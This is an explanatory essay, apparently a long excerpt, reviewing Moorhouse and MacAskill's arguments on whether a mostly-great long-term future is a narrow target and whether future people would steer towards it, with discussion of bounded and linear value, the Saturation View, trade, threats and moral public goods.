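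The definition also makes their thesis harder to believe. If a future that almost anyone would call wonderful is worth less than 0.5, then a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than a guarantee of that future. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this is counterintuitive. They add that people shouldn't always take the better gamble, since it might be wrong to risk everyone else's life even at good odds.

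### Wrongs that people fail to notice

Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid ranks fixed by birth. Moorhouse and MacAskill attribute this to prevailing moral beliefs rather than poverty, and note that even the victims often didn't see these arrangements as wrong. They think the present world also contains a moral catastrophe, meaning a very large loss of value. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being.

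People who don't care about animals can have other reasons to think that modern society has lost a large part of the value it could have had, even if they agree on little else. On most religious views, most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and socialists point to extreme inequality.

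This is good evidence that a society can have severe flaws without most of its members noticing. It is weaker evidence about a very rich future, because wealth and technology might remove many of the flaws without anyone aiming at goodness. For example, a society that can make meat cheaply without animals may stop farming them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person whose life is going badly only because of chronic pain, and would be close to ideal if the pain were cured. To rule out such an easy cure, they need to show that something could still be badly wrong after abundance arrives.

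### Common-sense utopia

They therefore describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. They use "easygoing liberalism" to mean the view that such a future is at least mostly great, because people get to live the lives they want.

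The description rules out the obvious wrongs, so any remaining flaw must be one the inhabitants might not mind. One possible flaw is that their society is too small. A galaxy full of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times more than a single flourishing solar system, but people who are already happy gain nothing when their society grows, so they may never feel that anything is missing.

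Even a huge civilisation could strike the wrong balance between population size and welfare per person. Suppose a fixed stock of resources can support either one trillion people with a lifetime welfare of 10 each, or a hundred trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, and that everyone in either population would be glad to be alive. On the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, the larger population is ten times better. On a critical-level view, a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some positive level. If that level is 2, the smaller population is worth 8 trillion and the larger one is worth minus 100 trillion, which is worse than having nobody. A society that chooses its population using the wrong theory could therefore lose all the value it would have gained by using the right one.

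Digital minds raise similar problems, and they may greatly outnumber biological ones. If people own them as they own software today, the minds might be far worse off than they could have been, even if they don't suffer. Owning them might be wrong in itself, even if they enjoy their work. If death is bad in itself, switching them off or heavily altering them might amount to killing on an enormous scale. But if digital minds have full rights, including the vote, and can multiply quickly, they will soon hold most of the political power, which anyone who thinks human values have special importance could regard as a near-total loss.

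Theories of well-being also favour very different outcomes once people can design new kinds of minds. At present, money, education and health help people on almost any theory. But a civilisation could fill space with machines in constant bliss that have no friendships, knowledge or autonomy. If conscious experience is all that matters, this might be the best possible outcome, and a rich human culture would be a waste of resources. The machines' lives might be worth almost nothing if friendship, knowledge and autonomy matter too.

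No rule for settling space is neutral. If whoever arrives first can claim a star system, a handful of people may end up with nearly everything. Dividing space equally among everyone alive at the time would give vast resources to people who have no use for them or would use them harmfully. Leaving most of the cosmos as a nature reserve is the only good outcome on some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, but on other views it wastes most of what was possible.

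Moorhouse and MacAskill list many more possible mistakes, such as banning the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, or caring too little about the future. The second mistake can lose a great deal of value. Suppose a society gives each year 2% less weight than the year before. It would accept a policy that makes next year one unit better and every year from two centuries on half a unit worse. Over a million years, that policy would lose about 500,000 units.

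They suspect that eutopia seems closer than it is for the same reason that people think one more promotion would make their lives nearly perfect. People who reached the imagined society would get used to it and see how much better things could be. This might explain the intuition without refuting it, since people can also get used to something excellent and stop appreciating it. The examples show that almost any way of organising the future would be a disaster on some moral view. That makes it hard to be confident that any particular future would be good, but it doesn't follow that the correct moral view, if there is one, is demanding.

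### Value as a product of factors

A single flaw could remove most of a future's value if that value is the product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. With ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1, a civilisation that scores 0.9 on every factor has a value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so it isn't mostly great. Scoring 0.8 on every factor gives a value of about 0.11, and reaching 0.5 requires about 0.93 on every factor. Nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give a value of only about 0.04.

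If value is instead the average of the factors, the civilisation that scores 0.9 on every factor is worth 0.9, the one that scores 0.8 on every factor is worth 0.8, and the one that scores 0.9 on all but one failed factor is worth 0.82. All three are mostly great, and the one that failed badly on a single factor is worth slightly more than the one that did fairly well on everything.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple random model in which each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034. The table below applies their definition of a best feasible future, the 99.99th percentile, to this model and two variations.

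| How the five factors combine | Average future, as a share of the best feasible | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 5% | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, perfectly correlated | 17% | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 55% | 62% |

Averaging the factor scores instead of multiplying them raises the estimated probability of a mostly-great future about a hundredfold, even though the scores themselves are the same. Correlation between the factors also makes a large difference to the estimate. If one cause, such as wise and well-informed government, tends to produce good scores on every factor, then treating the factors as independent makes the estimate too pessimistic.

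The evidence for multiplication is mostly analogy. Individual wealth roughly follows the distribution that a product of many factors would produce. A person who has everything except good mental health may have a life closer to the median than to the best lives. The second example suggests that goods interact, but multiplying by a score near zero would also imply that severe depression makes a life with close friends and meaningful work nearly worthless, and few people would say that. The truth could easily lie between a sum and a product. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer multiplication as one possible model and don't claim to derive it.

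The result also depends on the choice of best case. The paper's illustration uses the 99.9th percentile, which would raise the chance of a mostly-great future in the independent multiplied model from 0.6% to 1.6%. With the 99th percentile it would be about 5%. The paper fixes the standard so that an action that improves every future doesn't also raise the standard. It bases the standard on the probabilities that a much better-informed observer would assign, which nobody has access to today. The 50% line has no special significance, according to the paper, since going from 10% to 20% of the best feasible value is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%. As in the S × F model, a different best case changes how poor the average future looks but not which actions are best.

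### Fussy and easygoing views

The other main argument doesn't depend on multiplication. Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by how hard it is to get a future that is mostly great by each view's standards. They consider how likely such a future is if nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes as such. A view is fussy if the chance is very low, say below 1%, and easygoing if it is fairly high.

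The first argument concerns views, such as total utilitarianism, on which value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these views a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, unless someone else used the other galaxies well. Most futures in which civilization survives but stays small would be nearly worthless by comparison.

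On a linear view, the best future contains as many copies as possible of whatever arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, so filling the galaxies with anything else would fall short. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that this arrangement is probably far better than nearly all the alternatives. They cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They grant that Russell was probably exaggerating. Such reports are also weak evidence about minds that nobody has built, but the argument works even if there is only a modest chance that some uses of resources are enormously better than others, because that chance dominates the expected value.

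Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a reply that people with linear views could make. Utilitarians might care most about a small chance of creating infinite value, or about cooperating with distant civilisations that they can't communicate with but whose choices they can reason about. Once they had pursued the most promising options, extra resources would add less value. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that a future devoted to either aim would still have to be very specific and unusual.

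Linear views have a serious problem of their own. They imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far more valuable than a guaranteed common-sense utopia limited to the solar system. This is one reason to think that value has an upper limit. A simple formula with such a limit is x / (1 + x), where x is the amount of good measured in common-sense utopias. One such utopia is then worth 0.5, and no amount of good is worth more than 1.

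What the limit applies to matters a great deal. If it applies to the whole universe, the view is still fussy in practice. The universe may be infinite and probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, so humanity would be adding a little to an enormous existing total. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so two utopias would add almost exactly twice as much value as one, and the linear argument would apply again.

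An easygoing view therefore has to apply the limit to the difference humanity makes. Such views can, awkwardly, favour one option over another even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Much also depends on how they handle bad things.

Suppose humanity fills 10²² star systems, and all but one of them are good. If the formula applies to goods and bads separately, the goods are worth almost 1 and the one bad system is worth −0.5, so the total is about 0.5. If the bad system counts double, its value is about −0.67 and the total falls to about 0.33, so one bad system in 10²² removes two-thirds of the value. If the value of bads has no lower limit, even smaller amounts of them can wipe out all the value.

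If people instead subtract bads from goods before applying the formula, the same future is worth almost 1. This view is easygoing, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it has strange results. A million galaxies of suffering, cancelled out by enough galaxies of happiness, would be worth the same as extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would make that future mostly great. The view can also favour extinction if badness has no lower limit, the same problem that MacAskill and Assadi raised for defenders of maxipok.

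Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a narrow and implausible part of the range. The narrowness is weak evidence on its own, since people don't spread their confidence evenly over possible formulas and might reasonably put most of it on one easygoing view. The implausibility is stronger evidence, but it rests on judgements about worlds that contain millions of galaxies of suffering. Linear views have equally strange implications about small chances of vast rewards. Whether the target seems narrow depends a lot on which of these implications a reader finds easier to accept.

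### Moral uncertainty

Most people who think about these questions aren't certain of any one moral view. To combine several views, they have to decide how much is at stake on each. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by assigning one-third confidence to each of three utilitarian views.

| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
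| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Averaging the three views' values for common-sense utopia gives about 0.53, so it would count as mostly great. But the average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. Each column gives only the ratios between outcomes' values, so multiplying a whole column by 10,000 wouldn't change what that view recommends.

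A cautious option might have a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious option might have a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. With the numbers in the table, the cautious option scores about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, far worse than extinction.

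Moorhouse and MacAskill think a pairwise comparison is more plausible. Suffering adds up in the same way on the unbounded view and on the view with only an upper limit, so the worst feasible future should be equally bad on both. Making them equal requires multiplying the unbounded column by 10,000. The cautious option then scores about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667, which reverses the recommendation even though the probabilities and moral views are the same.

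They reject the first method because it depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under the first method, this discovery should have cut the unbounded view's influence on decisions of a fixed size by a factor of more than a billion, which seems absurd. Another method, which equalises how widely values vary on each view, scores the two options similarly, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

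On the methods for handling moral uncertainty that they find most plausible, the unbounded view has the most influence over choices between good futures, so the combined view is fussy. They also mention a way to resist this conclusion. Before knowing what the universe is like, someone with an unbounded view would most want influence in worlds where far more value is possible than in this one, and might trade away influence here to get it. How narrow the target is under moral uncertainty is likely to depend on the method used.

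### The Saturation View

MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney have since developed their own bounded view. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which MacAskill released as a draft in April, starts from problems with the total view. One is the Repugnant Conclusion, made famous by the philosopher Derek Parfit, that for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. The total view can also rank tiny chances of enormous rewards above excellent certainties, and it gives unclear answers when the number of people is infinite.

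MacAskill adds what he calls the monoculture problem, which compares two worlds. In one, vast numbers of people lead excellent and very different lives. In the other, the same number of people are all identical copies of the best-off person in the first. Most theories of population ethics favour the copies. Raising everyone in the varied world to the welfare of its best-off member would improve that world, if making people better off, and nobody worse off, is always an improvement. Its levels of welfare would then match those in the world of copies, so the two would be equally good if only the levels matter. The world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world.

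MacAskill thinks this is the wrong answer. He asks readers to imagine choosing how to spend an extremely long life. He expects most would prefer a wide range of wonderful experiences to endless repetition of the single best one, even if they could never get bored. If variety matters within a life, it may also matter across lives. Some of this intuition probably comes from the practical benefits of variety or from hedging against moral error, but he doesn't think these explain all of it.

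On the Saturation View, every possible kind of experience has a place on a map, with similar kinds close together. A good experience adds value at its own place and in the area around it, and each further similar experience adds a little less. The value of a world is the total added by good experiences, minus a similar total for bad ones.

MacAskill's toy version has a map of nine squares, and a square with welfare x is worth x / (1 + x). Suppose everyone has the same kind of experience, which spreads its welfare evenly over six squares. A total welfare of 6 makes each of those squares worth 0.5, for a total value of 3. Ten times as much welfare raises the total value only to about 5.5, and no amount can raise it above 6. A population with varied experiences can approach 9. Barely good experiences add welfare to only one square, so a world that contains nothing else can never be worth more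 than 1, however large its population, which blocks the Repugnant Conclusion.

The result comes from the assumption that barely good experiences cover only a small part of the map. MacAskill acknowledges that he chose this structure partly because it gives attractive answers. He also offers some independent support, such as the claim that creative insight or a sense of the sublime can't exist in a barely pleasant form. In the full theory, copies keep nearly all their value until there are huge numbers of them, so the theory matches the total view in ordinary cases.

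The target would be narrower if a future's value depended on its variety. In *The Saturation View*, a later post of replies to readers, MacAskill recalls an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Katja Grace, who both write on AI risk. Yudkowsky had warned of a civilisation that lacks only the human dislike of repetition and replays one perfect experience forever. Grace answered that it doesn't seem hard to specify something much better than that. MacAskill thinks that avoiding endless repetition isn't enough. A future full of joyful and highly diverse lives could still achieve a small fraction of the possible value if those lives all descended from human ways of living and left much of the range of possible lives unexplored. He adds that individuals who each pursue the best life for themselves might all choose the same one, so keeping the world varied would require coordination.

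Elliott Thornley objected that moving from the world of copies to the varied one makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill accepted this, but replied that anyone who thinks art or nature has value of its own already accepts similar trade-offs. Another reader suggested that the monoculture problem might belong to the theory of well-being instead. If good relationships require people to differ from each other, identical copies would have worse lives, and the best future would contain communities of different people. That future might still repeat the same community many times, but the reader found this much less troubling.

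Suffering is harder to deal with, and MacAskill calls it the strongest argument against the view. If bad experiences also saturate, then in a world that already contains enough suffering, one barely good life can outweigh an enormous amount of additional suffering of the same kind. A reader of Forethought's newsletter gave an example in which other people have already saturated certain kinds of bliss and torment. It could then be acceptable to move infinitely many people from that bliss to that torment so that one person can eat a sweet. If bad experiences instead add up without limit, preventing tiny chances of vast suffering takes priority in every decision. MacAskill argues that any view with a lower limit on value faces much the same difficulty.

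Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the idea of a map altogether, because variety creates value through discovery, as people work out in their own lives what is worth caring about. A planner who tried to fill in the map would miss this. This is an argument against using the theory as a blueprint, but it does not settle whether a varied world is better than a uniform one.

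### Whether abundance and freedom are enough

Easygoing liberals can deny that common-sense utopia lacks anything important. They may say that a future with a hundred billion happy and free people is clearly very good, and that this intuition is better evidence than any theory that gives such a future a value of 0.0001. Moorhouse and MacAskill take the intuition seriously but think that the alternative theories have worse consequences in other cases. That is a judgement about which unwelcome consequences to accept, and someone who finds it absurd to prefer a slim chance of eutopia to a wonderful certainty has reason to judge differently.

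Answering questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in April 2026, Moorhouse worried that scoring futures as fractions of the best feasible one has a "missing mood", because a future with a hundred-thousandth of that value sounds barren. Common-sense utopia might score that low, but its joy, freedom and discovery would still be real and could dwarf everything good that has happened so far. People could therefore have good lives in a future that scores low only because a far better one was feasible.

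He also described ways to stay optimistic that he considers less tenable than they look but "not totally doomed". Someone might care mainly about their own part of the universe and ask only that the rest avoid anything morally repugnant. Or the things they value might take few resources for other groups to provide, so they could get nearly all of what they want through trade. Others may trust that future people will discover what is good, or will reach the conclusions they themselves would reach after careful reflection.

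Moorhouse saw another disagreement about what a great future would look like. Some people want it to keep recognisably human values, and would find a civilisation run by AI successors empty even if those successors reflected carefully and did nothing offensive. Others, including Dan Faggella, who writes about a "worthy successor" to humanity, expect a great future to be radically different from the present. Both groups want to avoid obvious catastrophes from AGI, but they may disagree deeply about what should come next.

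One reader accepted that near-best futures are a narrow target but questioned whether anyone should aim at them. He compared society to a ship moving through better and worse waters, with a near-best future as an island. If the ship will probably miss the island, the crew might do more good by improving the ship and heading for calmer seas nearby. Moorhouse replied that he treats making great futures more likely as a rule of thumb for raising expected value, and that it would be a bad rule if it led people to gamble everything on a slim chance. He hopes that aiming high and making steady improvements will mostly involve the same actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. The reader referred him to the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who describes cases in which the nearest improvement lies in the opposite direction from the ideal.

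## Arguments about whether future people would steer towards the good

Even if very few possible futures are mostly great, people may still reach one by aiming at it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to powered flight, which is common because engineers worked towards it, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies. They consider whether most people will come to aim at the good, whether a minority could secure it by trading with everyone else, and whether it could come about with nobody aiming at it.

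In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated Flourishing, the expected value of the future given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. Some of the essay's arguments raised his estimate to close to 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. He reached these figures by judgement rather than calculation.

### Whether most people would converge

In the most hopeful case, most people with power come to understand accurately what makes a future good and want to bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this WAM-convergence, for "widespread, accurate, and motivational". The motivation they mean is wanting to do whatever is best, and changing course on learning what that is. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would carry on after learning that something else mattered more, doesn't have this motivation. If everyone would converge under good conditions,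 even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

One reason for optimism is that people with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom. Many of their disputes are also about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while having different ultimate goals. That agreement may not last once people can design new kinds of minds, because the best lives according to different theories of well-being would then be very different.

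People also have practical reasons to conform. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and the Church gave it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so even if their moral views are close now, they may end up very far apart after much more reflection.

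The moral progress of the last few centuries looks more encouraging, since most societies have turned against slavery and towards democracy and better treatment of women. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people with modern values are bound to think history moved in the right direction, because that history gave them their values. The trend also has several possible causes, none of which would keep pushing people towards moral truth after AGI. It may have been a single wave of change that would have gone differently if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal societies may have spread because they did better economically, an advantage that could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have grown alike because similarity made trade easier and war less likely.

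The record of moral progress may also be worse than it looks. A total utilitarian could regard the move to smaller families as an enormous loss, since the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Many past reforms succeeded because the victims campaigned for themselves, which chickens and people who never come to exist can't do. Designers could also make digital minds that never complain about servitude. This objection is stronger than the one about hindsight because it applies even if all the past changes were real improvements.

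AI could help people reflect by correcting factual and logical errors. Each person might run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to become better at ethical reasoning than any human, but they doubt that people will want to act on its conclusions. Many may only want advice that fits their existing outlook, just as politicians choose advisers who broadly agree with them. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after ages of reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but they would probably still buy the present.

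Wei Dai raised a more basic problem in a comment on MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026). People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they can't simply set up a process in which the better arguments win. Dai thinks they would first need a convincing account of how to reason about philosophical questions, which nobody has. Dai also thinks people hold moral views partly to gain status, and that few will admit it.

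Great wealth might make people more altruistic. Once someone has every comfort they want, even a weak wish to do good could determine how they spend the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that most resources will probably go towards whichever desires are slowest to be satisfied, but those desires may be selfish. Someone might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or want more galaxies than a rival has. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return, though this is weak evidence about how people millions of times richer would behave.

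Altruists might also gain influence by being patient. People who care about the distant future save more and may have more children, so their values could spread over time. But patient people can also be selfish or mistaken, and the most important decisions may come too early for this slow growth to matter.

The main argument against convergence addresses both moral realism and antirealism. If there are moral facts, good arguments might lead everyone to believe them, but the truth could strike most people as alien. Externalists think a person can sincerely believe stealing is wrong without being any less inclined to steal. If they are right, a whole society could agree on the correct view and ignore it. Internalists think moral beliefs motivate people. If so, people who suspect that acting on the truth would require sacrifices have a reason not to learn it, much as some people avoid hearing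 about their duty to give to charity.

If there are no such facts, and what is best depends on each person's preferences after ideal reflection, people would find it easier to care about the answer but would have little reason to reach the same one. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would need to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best from a vast range, including many that nobody has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are far too weak to settle this. People can also reflect in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to their first intuitions or by refusing to move too far from their present values.

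The antirealist half of this argument assumes that only a narrow range of futures would count as good. People with easygoing views need much less agreement, since many different futures would satisfy them. The realist half relies on a guess that the correct moral view is far from what people already want. If that view turned out to be close to common sense, motivating people to act on it would be less of a problem.

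Someone who expects no convergence might conclude that they should seek as much power as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that if nobody converges, and a person with a billionth of the world's power increases it a hundredfold, the future might improve by about one part in a million by that person's standards. If humans, AI systems and aliens would largely converge, with S at 80% and F at 10%, raising S by one part in a hundred thousand would do as much good, and they think someone who devoted their life to it could raise it by more. So they recommend acting mostly as though convergence is possible. The comparison wouldn't persuade someone who thought broad convergence was thousands of times less likely than no convergence.

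Even if people would converge under good conditions, they may never get those conditions. Humanity could die out, or competition could shape the future without anyone choosing it. False ideas might spread because they are catchy, and lock-in might come before people have worked out what to aim for.

### Trade between people who disagree

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly-great future is more likely to come from trade. Only some people need to aim at the good, perhaps as few as one in a million, provided they can bargain with the rest.

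Suppose there are 100 nearby star systems and 10,000 distant ones. A majority cares only about nearby systems, with diminishing returns, so that *n* of them are worth √*n* by its standards. A minority cares only about distant systems and values each one equally. The majority starts with 99 nearby systems and 9,900 distant ones, and the minority starts with one nearby system and 100 distant ones. The minority then swaps its nearby system for all of the majority's distant ones. The majority's score rises from 9.95 to 10, and the minority's rises from 100 to 10,000. The majority gains little but gives up nothing it values, and the minority, which started with 1% of all the systems, gets the best possible outcome by its own standards.

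Groups can also share the same resources. If some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they might create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. AI could make such deals easier to find, negotiate and enforce.

The gains from trade are much smaller if both sides value all resources linearly and each wants to fill the same galaxies with something very specific. Similar views can make trade harder. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, each may gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares about the environment, than with the other. So if the correct view is linear, the outcome depends heavily on how much its supporters own before any trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an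 altruist, altruists would then make up only about 1% of the people competing for distant galaxies, and they might not agree with each other.

Threats could cancel the gains from trade. In the star systems example, suppose the majority threatens to fill 100 of the distant systems with suffering unless the minority makes further concessions. The minority refuses, the majority carries out the threat, and the rest of the exchange goes ahead. If the minority thinks a system full of suffering is 100 times as bad as a good system is good, its score is 9,900 − 10,000, or −100. It would have been better off keeping its original 100 systems, even though the threat affected only 1% of the distant ones. If the minority gives in instead, it avoids the suffering but loses resources. People with the correct moral view may be especially vulnerable to threats, because they may be less willing to make them.

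The table shows whether Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade would lead to a mostly-great future, depending on which moral view is correct and whether a small but meaningful share of resources goes into carrying out threats.

| Correct moral view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, which applies after subtracting bads from goods; bads don't weigh heavily | Likely | Likely |
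| The same, but bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit, and goods and bads count separately | Unlikely, and the future may be worse than extinction | Likely |
| Value is linear; bads don't weigh heavily | Unlikely, unless the view combines unusually well with others | Unlikely, with the same exception |
| Value is linear; bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Preventing threats makes the biggest difference on views with an upper limit on value, which also need the fewest resources to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think society should try hard to prevent threats, even if this requires some sacrifice, and should give a small share of resources to views that need only a little. They admit that they haven't studied threats in depth. Researchers publish little about threats, partly because spreading knowledge of them could make them more common.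 It is also unclear whether every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

Trade can fail for more ordinary reasons. If only a few people hold power, the correct view may have no supporters among them. A majority could ban something that it cares little about but a minority values greatly. Timing also matters, because people who bargain today might be content with ordinary comforts, which require few resources. Once they are rich enough to have all of those, they may start competing for distant galaxies.

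### Good outcomes that nobody aims at

The world became far richer over the last few centuries, although hardly anyone was trying to enrich the whole world. Adam Smith explained that the butcher and the baker provide dinner out of self-interest. Perhaps people who pursue what is good for themselves could produce a great future in the same way.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a combination of views on which self-interested people might steer towards the good. On these views, the value of the future is the total of everyone's well-being, and having a good experience tends to make people recognise it as good, so they would gradually discover the same excellent experiences. But the best experiences might be possible only for very different kinds of minds. A bat can't find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat, and humans might face the same obstacle. Selfish people also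 have no reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and may have a reason to create unhappy servants.

Some valuable things might come about because they are useful for other purposes. Nearly any ambitious project requires knowledge and engineering, for example, and these may also be valuable in themselves. But people usually produce less of something when they merely find it useful than when they want it for its own sake. Someone who buys books to be well read will own fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible. Such by-products could make the future very good by today's standards, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were enough to hit a narrow target.

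### Moral public goods

Many people may care about the good a little, but not enough to pay for it on their own. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, discusses this situation. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Everyone who wants it benefits when it exists, whether or not they helped pay for it.

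Suppose 1,000 parties each have one unit of resources, and each values a unit spent on a shared moral aim at 0.01 of a unit of its own consumption. A party that alone gives its unit to this aim loses 1 and gains 0.01, so nobody gives. If all give, each gets value worth 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 units, ten times what it would have had by keeping its own. An agreement that everyone gives is worthwhile for any group of more than 100.

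The agreement has to be binding, though. If the other 999 parties give and one keeps its unit, that party gets 9.99 from the shared aim plus 1 from its own consumption. This total of 10.99 is more than the 10 it would get by giving too. Each party would therefore prefer to keep its unit while the others give, which economists call free-riding.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also work through a larger case, with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person wants some basic goods, with diminishing returns, and simulations of themselves, which they value linearly. Each also cares about a shared good, but values a dollar spent on their own simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

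| Who decides | Basic goods | Simulations of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, the shared good receives $10 billion for each dollar a person gives up. That is enough to outweigh their strong preference for simulations, but would not be with fewer than 5 billion people. The paper tentatively recommends spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax people for shared aims.

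Voluntary contracts often fail to fund shared goods in one paper's model. In an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others sign. A single refusal ruins the deal if everyone has to sign, but a lower threshold, such as 90%, tempts people to leave it to others. With 1,000 people who value the shared good at 1% of their own consumption, a contract with a 90% threshold succeeds only about 33% of the time. With 100 million people who value it at 0.001%, the contract almost never succeeds, even though each signatory would get $900 worth of benefit for $1. Advanced technology might make the problem worse, because people could alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good and so avoid being asked to pay.

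The paper also considers evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains vast numbers of agents who reason alike, one agent's decision to fund a shared good is evidence that many others will do the same. An agent who accepted this would have no reason to free-ride, and even a dictator might fund shared aims. But the argument applies only to agents who accept a disputed theory of rational choice and believe their decisions are correlated with those of distant strangers.

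Nobody knows whether future people will have the preferences assumed in the example of the 1,000 parties. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, even when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought. If that continues, coordination won't increase what they give. Spreading resources widely can also reduce spending on shared aims when people can't coordinate. A dictator whose selfish wants have diminishing returns may satisfy them and spend the rest on shared aims, but if the same resources were divided among millions of people, each would spend their share on their own selfish wants.

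People might also agree on a bad aim, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively. Nationalists who value their own nation's benefit 100 times as much as the universal good would achieve more of what they value by working with a billion compatriots for their nation than with 10 billion people worldwide for the universal good. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor still expect coordination to help on the whole, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. If they are right, then as long as people are at least a little altruistic, how altruistic they are might matter less and what they agree on might matter more.

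### Whether markets would be enough

Simon, a commenter on MacAskill's post, argued in January 2026 that markets might be the best route to a good future. Markets would let a good future emerge without anyone having to define it in advance. He proposed having more than one superintelligence, so that nobody has a monopoly, and taxing activities that harm others. The hard part would be designing competition rules and taxes that still work when superintelligent systems are involved.

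Simon said that theorems in economics show that markets without failures maximise social welfare. Ord replied that this is a common misconception. The first theorem shows only that such markets reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. An outcome in which one person lives wonderfully and 8 billion live in misery might meet that condition. The second theorem shows that markets can reach the best outcome after a suitable transfer of wealth, but the transfer may account for most of the benefit. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential, but still thought that markets with redistribution were a good place to start because societies already have institutions for both.

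The example of the 1,000 parties raises a different difficulty. The parties start with equal resources, and none has a monopoly or harms anyone else, so Simon's competition rules and taxes on harms would change nothing. Each party would still spend its unit on itself and end up with 1 instead of 10. A defender of markets could reply that an unfunded public good is itself a market failure, which a government can correct by subsidising contributions. That would work in principle, but the government would have to fund the subsidies through taxes and decide which aims deserved them. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor recommend something close to this, and it gives government a much larger role than preventing monopolies and taxing harms.

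Markets would still be useful for exchanges like the swap of star systems, where each side can keep what it owns until the other hands over its part. They wouldn't help those who have nothing to trade, such as animals or digital minds without property, unless somebody with money cared about them.

### Whether the outcome is already settled

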